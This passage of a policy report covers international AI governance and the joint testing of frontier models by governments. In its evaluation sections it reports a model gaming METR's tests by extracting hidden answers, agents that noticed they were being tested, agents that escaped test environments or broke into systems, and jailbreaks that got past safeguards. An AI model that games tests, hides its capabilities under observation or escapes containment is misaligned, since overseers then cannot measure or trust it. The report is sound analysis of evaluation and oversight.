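Opt-outs can leave a rule with little effect. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, reports that the United States formally rejected the latest amendments to the health regulations, which took effect in September 2025. A few other countries did the same, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. The United States had proposed the 2022 changes that shortened the deadlines. The health rules still work fairly well among the remaining states because diseases can start anywhere and each additional country that reports them helps. Frontier AI is much more concentrated, so an opt-out by the United States alone would leave most of the leading developers outside an AI annex.

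A treaty without opt-outs binds every party to later updates, but fewer states may be willing to join it. The Montreal Protocol could bind dissenters because its parties had already agreed on the goal. Its preamble makes the elimination of ozone-depleting substances the ultimate objective, so a vote on an adjustment is mostly about how fast to get there. Governments have no comparable agreement on AI. They have not decided whether a model that can break into a company's network should stay off the market, go only to approved users, or merely lead to a phone call between governments. Without such an agreement, a technical committee that had to choose between a 5% and a 50% threshold would be making the political decision itself, and governments that lost would have good reason to call the result illegitimate.

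States also need a reason to comply. Finlay presents ICAO as a model for AI because it replaced a patchwork of national rules and contributed to a dramatic fall in accident rates. But the states that signed the Chicago Convention wanted their aircraft and crews to be able to operate in each other's airspace. Article 33 obliges states to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards, so a government that ignored the standards could lose routes. An AI developer, by contrast, can serve foreign customers over the internet without sending anything physical across a border, and it can keep its best model for its own research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were not a product on sale.

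AI companies have one reason to want common rules, because a firm that sells in 30 countries would rather pass one set of tests than 30. The annex design therefore looks fairly promising for commercial products. It looks much weaker for military systems and for models that a company uses only internally, because rivals gain little from compatibility there and may benefit a lot from secrecy.

### Standards bodies and the EU code in 2026

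Technical standards bodies already revise AI rules without treaties. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes F.748.44, a standard that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted in March 2025. Its backers call it the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models on which many AI products run. They are now turning it into a testing system, led by a Chinese state-backed academy. In July 2026 the ITU also launched a group on verifying the identity of AI agents.

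Bilel Jamoussi, a senior ITU official, argued at the July meeting that standards are the most practical entry point for cooperation. His colleague Tomas Lamanauskas thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. The ITU produces standards, so both have an interest in standards being seen as important. Stokel-Walker adds that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. Chinese institutions have organised themselves for this work, while one Western participant complained that executives in his region no longer know what the ITU is. Like a treaty annex, an ITU standard can be updated quickly, but no treaty obliges anyone to use it.

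The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations that brings a model into the strictest class. The change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is close to tacit acceptance, except that individual member states can't opt out.

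The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how they can do this, including the details of testing. Independent experts drafted the code with about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code can be revised without new legislation, and the AI Office is supposed to encourage revisions as standards develop. However, it largely leaves companies to define their own levels of risk, so it lacks the common thresholds that an AI annex would contain.

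Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, so Meta has to show by other means that any model it sells in the EU meets the same legal duties. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

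## How governments test the same AI model together

Governments can use each other's test results only if a test gives similar scores no matter which government runs it. Running a test involves many small choices about how to present tasks to a model and how to mark its answers, and these choices can affect the scores. When three government institutes first ran the same tests on the same model in 2024, their scores on one test differed by more than nine percentage points.

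### What has to match

Suppose two institutes run the simulated break-in at a small company with the same agent. One reports a 30% success rate and the other 60%. Before they conclude anything about the agent, they have to compare how they ran the test:

- Both need the same version of the model. Developers often go on training a model after releasing it, and two saved versions, called checkpoints, can share a name. Some hosting companies also run compressed copies that perform worse.
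- The prompts, meaning the written instructions, have to be the same or equally good.
- An agent needs tools and scaffolding, the software that carries out the model's commands and shows it the results. It may fail at one institute only because a tool is missing there.
- The number of attempts changes what a score means. An agent that succeeds in 30% of single runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.
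- The token budget limits how much text the agent can read and write before the run stops. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.
- Models and their safeguards work better in some languages than in others.
- The graders, whether people, programs or other AI models, need to apply the same scoring rule. One grader may give credit for reaching the right machine and another only for fetching the hidden file.

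*Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network (now called NAAIMES), recommends that evaluators always mark answers in the same way. It allows them to adapt prompts if the aim is to find out the most that each model can do, as long as they record what they changed and how it affected the scores. Identical prompts can be unfair for that purpose because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. Two institutes can therefore either use the same prompts or put equal effort into their prompts, and the two approaches can give different results.

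### One model with three time horizons

The scoring rule alone can change a result more than twentyfold. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

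| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The middle figure is so uncertain because excluding the cheating left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

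If two governments had agreed to meet once a model passed 50 hours, one could have called the meeting while the other saw no reason for it. Both scoring rules are defensible. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model can write good software. An official worried about hacking may care more that the model found a flaw in the test, because finding flaws is also a skill.

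METR concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### From San Francisco to San Diego

Governments announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 that they intended to cooperate on AI safety science. Their institutes launched the Network in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair. Its mission statement, International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), describes the institutes as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the Network planned to work on testing models, assessing the risks of advanced AI and managing synthetic content, such as AI-generated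 images.

The Network's members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when they met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator at the same time. When it announced the change, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology stressed that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it. The new name fits the Network's earlier work, since its joint tests had always focused more on how to measure a model than on whether the model was dangerous.

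### Three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, all from 2024 and 2025. The models they tested are now well behind the frontier, but the lessons about method still apply.

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models on fraud and data leaks, two others on hacking |
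| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | Requests involving crime, privacy and intellectual property; attempts to bypass safeguards; hacking | Fraud, leaks of private information, hacking |
| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore (language tests), UK (hacking); Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Singapore (fraud and leaks); UK, EU AI Office and Australia (hacking) |

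The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how institutes in the pilot got different scores from the same model. On the mathematics test, the American institute scored Llama at 96.4%, the British one at 94.8% and Singapore's at 89.9%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

The institutes exchanged code and transcripts and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on the length of its reasoning. A right answer can count as wrong if the program looks for it in the wrong place, or if the model reaches the limit before giving it. After the institutes corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

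On the reading test, the scores differed because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American institute spent extra time on detailed instructions, let the model reason step by step and got 82.7 out of 100. Singapore's institute gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5, while the British institute gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3. None of these is Llama's true score, and the institutes found it more informative to report the spread of scores across prompts. They also discussed agreeing on an experiment's details in writing before running it.

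In the language exercise, members translated or checked questions in languages including Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages, which removed many of the differences between sites. Marking the replies consistently was harder. An AI model graded them, and people who knew each language then reviewed them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the AI grader's results looked fairly comparable across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with it in several, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also interpreted some replies differently despite detailed guides, and the Network recommended clearer marking criteria.

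The hacking tests went more smoothly than the pilot because the institutes agreed on the prompts at the start and all used Inspect, the UK institute's software. The United States helped analyze the exercise, but it is not among the participants named at the front of the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which first appeared in June 2025.

The United States is also not among the participants in the agent exercise, although the hacking tests used its institute's version of one set of tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Network gave agents 156 tasks per language, such as creating a fake identity or reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Human graders judged that the larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average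 and the smaller one in about 23%. The two AI graders disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. For instance, they passed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

A model can also look safe because it is incompetent, which can mislead governments that compare only safety scores. Both models seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team suspected that the models were unable to follow those instructions or use the tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

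For the hacking tests, three institutes started from the same settings and changed one at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference overall, partly because the agents found ways around a missing tool. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off.

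Faults in the tests themselves were a bigger concern. A search for typical error messages found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave agents the wrong file name, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues recommend trying out settings on a few tasks for each model, setting the token budget above the point where more tokens stop helping, and checking that every task is solvable.

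### What the Network has done in 2026

In 2026 the Network has mostly written guidance. In February it published points of agreement from its San Diego meeting, and in July it completed its first best-practice document, when members met in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British institute's account of the Seoul meeting, mentions no fourth joint exercise. The members plan to write more guidance, especially on agents.

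The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (July 2026) is for organisations that assess AI models for governments and businesses. Much of its advice follows from problems in the joint exercises. It recommends that evaluators keep full transcripts, record the model's version and host, run each question several times, and check AI graders against human judgement on a sample of answers.

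NAAIMES also warns against adjusting prompts on the questions used for the final score, since this can inflate the result. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the final test. Cybench, a set used in two of the joint exercises, has 40 hacking tasks, so this split would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score. The advice therefore works much better for large sets of short questions than for the long tasks that matter most for agents.

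The document does not cover tests of agents, of safeguards, or of what a model tends to do unasked. Leaving out agents is a serious gap, because the most worrying results of 2026 have come from them. It was reasonable for the Network to start with simpler tests, because new evaluators are likely to run those first, and it refers readers to other organisations' work on agents.

### How quickly a result ages

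UK AISI tests agents on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. UK AISI reported that it also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had finished Cooling Tower when Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* described the institute's earlier tests.

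Ten runs are too few to show how much better the newer checkpoint was. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of finishing each run, luck would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but these runs don't establish that the model had become twice as good.

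The name "Claude Mythos Preview" covered both checkpoints, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave the newer one to its partners. A foreign government that relied on the April result in May would have had an accurate report on an older checkpoint than the one those partners were using. Joint tests are especially prone to this problem because they are slow, since several institutes have to agree on a method, translate the tasks and compare results. The full report on the language exercise, for example, came out four months after the first results.

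### Where shared tests fall short

A test becomes saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer show which is better. The institutes acknowledged that the pilot's mathematics and reading tests were probably saturated, but said they wanted to practise working together, not to learn anything new about Llama. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but saturated tests would not help a government decide whether to restrict a frontier model. UK AISI can use harder simulations, but one of them, Cooling Tower, went from unsolved to solved within weeks.

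Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. During the agent exercise, an agent told to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number did so, while describing the task as an exercise and urging responsible use of "such simulations". The graders noticed at least seven such cases in English across the two models. An agent that realises it is being tested may do something harmful because it thinks nobody will get hurt, or it may behave better than it would in real use, so awareness can bias a score in either direction.

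Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any signs that a model knew it was being tested alongside its score, but acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without saying so and that measuring this is an unsolved problem. METR found substantial awareness of testing in GPT-5.6 Sol, which still misbehaved openly. If future models misbehaved much less in tests, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Realistic tests also carry a risk, since an agent may reach real people or systems. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports such a case in a UK AISI exercise in July 2026.

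Even a perfectly realistic test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten runs in a row about 6% of the time. A model may also fail because it ran out of tokens. Setting the token budget above the point where more tokens stop helping worked for the models of 2025, but The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview's results were still improving at UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the agent exercise's standard budget. If such a model doesn't finish a task within the limit, it might still finish with more tokens.

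Successes also need careful interpretation. UK AISI says that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. An agent that completes the attack has shown that it can take over a small, poorly protected network. That is already a concern, but the agent may still be unable to take over a bank's network. NAAIMES combines several kinds of test to address these limits. This reduces the risk of missing an ability, but no combination can prove that a model lacks it.

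### Agreeing on the score but not on the limit

The Network's members agree that an evaluation needs a clear purpose, estimates of uncertainty and a report that others can check, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They have not agreed on any score at which a developer should withhold a model. The report on the language exercise warns against treating its results as a sign that a model is unsafe or fit for release, and the 2026 guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

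Two governments could agree that a model completes a simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs and still disagree about what to do. One might keep the model off the market because criminals could use it, while the other might want its own companies to have it quickly so that they can find and fix their weaknesses. More runs would not settle the disagreement, because it is about which risks are worth taking.

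Governments have good reasons to keep agreements on measurement separate from agreements on limits. Technical staff can compare transcripts without a mandate to negotiate, and a government is more likely to share a bad result if doing so doesn't automatically commit it to a ban. Reliable measurements would also be useful to governments that never agree on a limit.

However, the separation is not complete. In the agent exercise, graders could not mark some answers until they had decided whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, a privacy question that countries answer differently. The members also left open whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Without one, a government has little basis for choosing between a limit of 10% and one of 60%.

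In its contribution to the Network's 2026 work, as summarised by UK AISI, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. To follow this advice in joint testing, governments would have to discuss the limits at which they would act before the institutes choose their tests, but they would not have to adopt a common limit. If one government would act at 10% and another at 60%, the institutes would know to plan enough runs to tell whether a model had passed either figure.

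## When one country can rely on another's tests

Governments can test a model jointly only if they all have access to it. Most can't get access, so they have to decide whether to trust someone else's results. Under mutual recognition, one state formally accepts another's tests or certificates in place of its own. Aviation authorities have done this for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed how it can fail. Governments are still arguing about who may have access to frontier AI models.

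### What a tester can see, and when

| Access | What the tester gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product as customers use it | Whether an ordinary user can get harmful help |
| Model without safeguards | A version that rarely refuses, with its filters switched off | What someone could do with the model after defeating its safeguards |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Abilities that appear only after further training; signs inside the model that it recognises a test |
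| Internal records | Logs, training details, incident reports, interviews with staff | How the model behaves in the developer's own work |

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information useful to an attacker from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Other governments could run similar tests, since the products are sold to the public. But GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to produce statistically significant results or compare the four products.

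A tester with only public access also can't tell whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need the model's weights to mount stronger attacks and to retrain it, and documents to understand how the developer built it.

The timing of a tester's access matters as much as its depth. A tester who gets a model a month before release can find a flaw while the developer can still fix it easily, but one who gets it on release day can only warn people. Even access a month before release may come too late, because developers use new models internally first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were in an internal exercise.

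### Why most governments depend on others

Few governments have the staff to run their own tests. UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described it as one of the world's largest and best-funded efforts of its kind. The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

Computing power is another obstacle. Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's pilot exercise, consists of 405 billion numbers, called weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips holds 640. A ministry would need at least two such servers or a compressed copy of the model, which might score lower. Meta published Llama's weights, so testers could run the model without asking permission, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights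 of their best models, and outsiders test those models on the developer's terms.

A government can require access by law from a developer based in its country. Britain has no major developer of its own, although the American-owned Google DeepMind is based in London. UK AISI works by voluntary agreement and had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

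### How Washington held back models from British testers

The United States had begun to control early access before any dispute with Britain. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that Washington had told it to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that the Commerce Department ended the order to Anthropic on 30 June.

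A minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had already seen both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only approved partners got access, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests.

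Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute their newest models until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Washington said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a serious argument because a model that can find unknown flaws in software gives its first users a head start, and every extra organisation with access is another target for spies. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official also says that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either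 the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the Americans had finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it before release.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had dropped its request, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the speech, quoted at length in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited weeks of talks with the US government and developers, some at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland.

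The announcement left much unclear. Washington's reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named was Google's. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, notes that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

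The two allies settled the dispute by talking, and only about six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's speech. Still, British testing of American models needs permission from both the developer and the US government, and British law can't compel the US government to give it. Even a friendly policy of "America first, then partners" could defeat the purpose of testing before launch. If US agencies take their full 30 days and the developer launches on day 31, British testers get the model at the same time as customers, and governments that rely on UK AISI's results get no early warning either.

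### Other routes to a model

The European Union doesn't have to rely on goodwill, because since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and to request access to a model through the developer's interface, its source code or other technical means. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is enough to incur one. In September a Commission spokesman went further and mentioned recalling models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

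The Commission has so far mostly asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

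On 6 November the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she describes formal investigations as possible but does not say that the Commission has started any.

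It is unclear how far the EU's power extends. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that many experts think the AI Act does not cover tests before a model goes on sale, while a Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The EU may have no power over a model offered only in the United States, as Mythos 5.1 was at first. If a US export order forbade what the EU demanded, a US developer would probably obey the order and, if it had to, stop selling the model in Europe.

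The American institute has depended on agreements with AI companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. NIST, the US standards agency to which the institute belongs, says the institute later worked with UK AISI to find security problems at both companies, and that the companies then made improvements.

The institute's position has since weakened. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some observers think this could bring it money and influence, while critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings. National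 security agencies have a separate set of classified tests under the June order, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

Two developers have offered another route: embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this on 12 September 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a model in internal use, before any release, which neither a customer nor a foreign regulator can do.

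Neither pledge is legally binding. The Associated Press reported in November that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. They can also redact what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. A foreign government gains little from an embedded evaluator that isn't allowed to share what it has seen.

### How aviation authorities accept each other's certificates

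Before an aircraft goes into service, a regulator has to issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety rules. The authority in the manufacturer's country does most of the assessment. For Boeing this is the FAA, and for Airbus it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). An authority elsewhere then validates the design and issues its own certificate without repeating every test.

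Under an EU-US agreement in force since 2011, the aviation regulators EASA and the FAA concentrate on features that are new or unusual, or on which their rules differ. They accept each other's findings on the rest, and approve many simple changes with little or no technical review. This avoids much duplicated work, but it depends on the first authority having looked closely itself.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, false readings from a single sensor caused MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators then stopped relying on the American certificate one after another:

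- 11 March: China grounds the aircraft first, and Indonesia follows the same day. The FAA tells other authorities that it still considers the aircraft airworthy.
- 12 March: Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom ground it, then EASA does so for the whole EU. The FAA says it sees no basis for a grounding.
- 13 March: Canada grounds it, and the United States does so a few hours later.

The United States knew the design of the Boeing 737 MAX best, but it was among the last countries to ground the plane. The FAA said it was waiting for data that linked the two crashes, and it cited new evidence from the wreckage and from satellite tracking when it finally ordered the grounding. Other authorities had no better data, but they preferred to risk an unnecessary grounding. They didn't need anyone's permission because each state controls its own airspace.

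The FAA then invited nine other authorities, including EASA and China's, to examine how it had certified the aircraft. The group, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. This practice is legal and common because regulators can rarely hire enough specialists. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

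The reviewers found that Boeing had not presented MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents or kept them up to date as the design changed. FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The reviewers also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. Foreign authorities had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, and they couldn't tell from the certificate how little independent checking had been done.

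Several authorities then did their own checks. EASA told the FAA in April 2019 that it would approve the design changes itself and carry out a broader review, and its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly that November. EASA followed ten weeks later and temporarily barred autopilot use on certain high-precision approaches, a restriction the FAA had not imposed. China set out its conditions only in December 2021, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Trade tensions may explain part of that delay, so countries can also use the right to check again as a pretext.

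### When relying on a test is justified

The 737 MAX case suggests that a government should rely on a foreign test only if the tester is independent, outsiders can scrutinize the method, the government can repeat the test, and someone faces consequences if the information behind it was false. AI testing only partly meets these conditions.

UK AISI is publicly funded and doesn't answer to any developer, but it depends on developers for access, which gives it a reason not to offend them. CAISI's informal reporting to the White House is a problem for foreign governments, because the administration wants American companies to stay ahead. The EU's AI Office looks more independent of American developers than either, though it hasn't yet published an evaluation that others could use. Embedded evaluators may see the most, but Boeing's experience is a reason to be wary of people who check a company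 from inside it, even if someone else pays them.

Britain is fairly open about its testing. UK AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, and released more of its research tools in June 2026. However, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute is testing. The American testing framework is open only to the companies taking part, according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group. Some secrecy is reasonable. GAO, for example, withheld its prompts because they would help attackers. Aviation authorities share confidential design data with each other but not with the public, and AI institutes could do the same with their test questions.

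The EU has a legal right to re-test models on its market. Britain can re-test American models as long as the developers and the US government agree, and most other countries can test them only through the public interface. AI developers can replace a model without changing its name, while aircraft makers need approval to change a certified design.

Liability in aviation falls mainly on the manufacturer. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Suing the certifier is much harder, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the government was not liable for negligent checks during certification. In AI, the EU can fine developers for giving it incorrect or misleading answers, and a 2024 directive requires member states to treat software as a product in liability law from 9 December 2026. But a developer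 can stop cooperating with UK AISI without breaking any law.

A government should apply these conditions more strictly to a report that a model is safe than to a report that it is dangerous. If a foreign institute reports that a model can break into a company's network and supplies the transcripts, other governments can check the claim without running the model, and acting on a false alarm may do little harm. A report that a model is safe requires much more trust, because the tester may have had too little access or stopped too early. Governments can therefore begin by accepting each other's warnings, and wait to accept safety certificates until they can see the methods and repeat the tests.

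## How an international scientific panel keeps up with the evidence

A government that can't repeat another country's tests still has to judge what the published results show overall. The UN Panel and the older International AI Safety Report now help with this. Neither can make a company hand over data, but both can compare conflicting studies and explain where experts disagree.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites an American finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A labour minister who knew only one of these results could easily plan for the wrong problem. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That is plausible,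 though differences in how the researchers measured employment could explain part of the gap.

### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets three-year terms for the Panel's 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity and don't speak for their governments or employers. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

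The Panel must give the UN one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it can add thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. It may therefore write that a safeguard often fails, but not that governments should ban the models that rely on it. Its mandate covers only civilian AI, so it would not extend to assessing an agent's escape from an army's test.

The resolution asks Panel members to synthesize "existing research" and lets them consult outside experts informally, but it doesn't oblige any state or company to answer their questions. If the Panel wanted to know how often AI agents break out of test environments at each major developer, it would have to rely on what the developers had published or were willing to tell it.

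UN officials provide the secretariat but do not review or approve the findings, according to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Governments still have some influence because the Panel depends on existing UN resources and donations. The General Assembly can also reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in the session that opens in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029.

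States no longer agreed when they voted on the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 UN members did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer reports that the United States also called the UN's selection of 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates "nontransparent". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, citing his links to a state-owned bank.

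Despite the American vote, the Panel has two American members, along with two Chinese and two German experts. But the vote makes the US government less likely to act on the findings or press American developers to help.

### Three assessments in 2026

| | UN preliminary report | UN thematic brief | International AI Safety Report |
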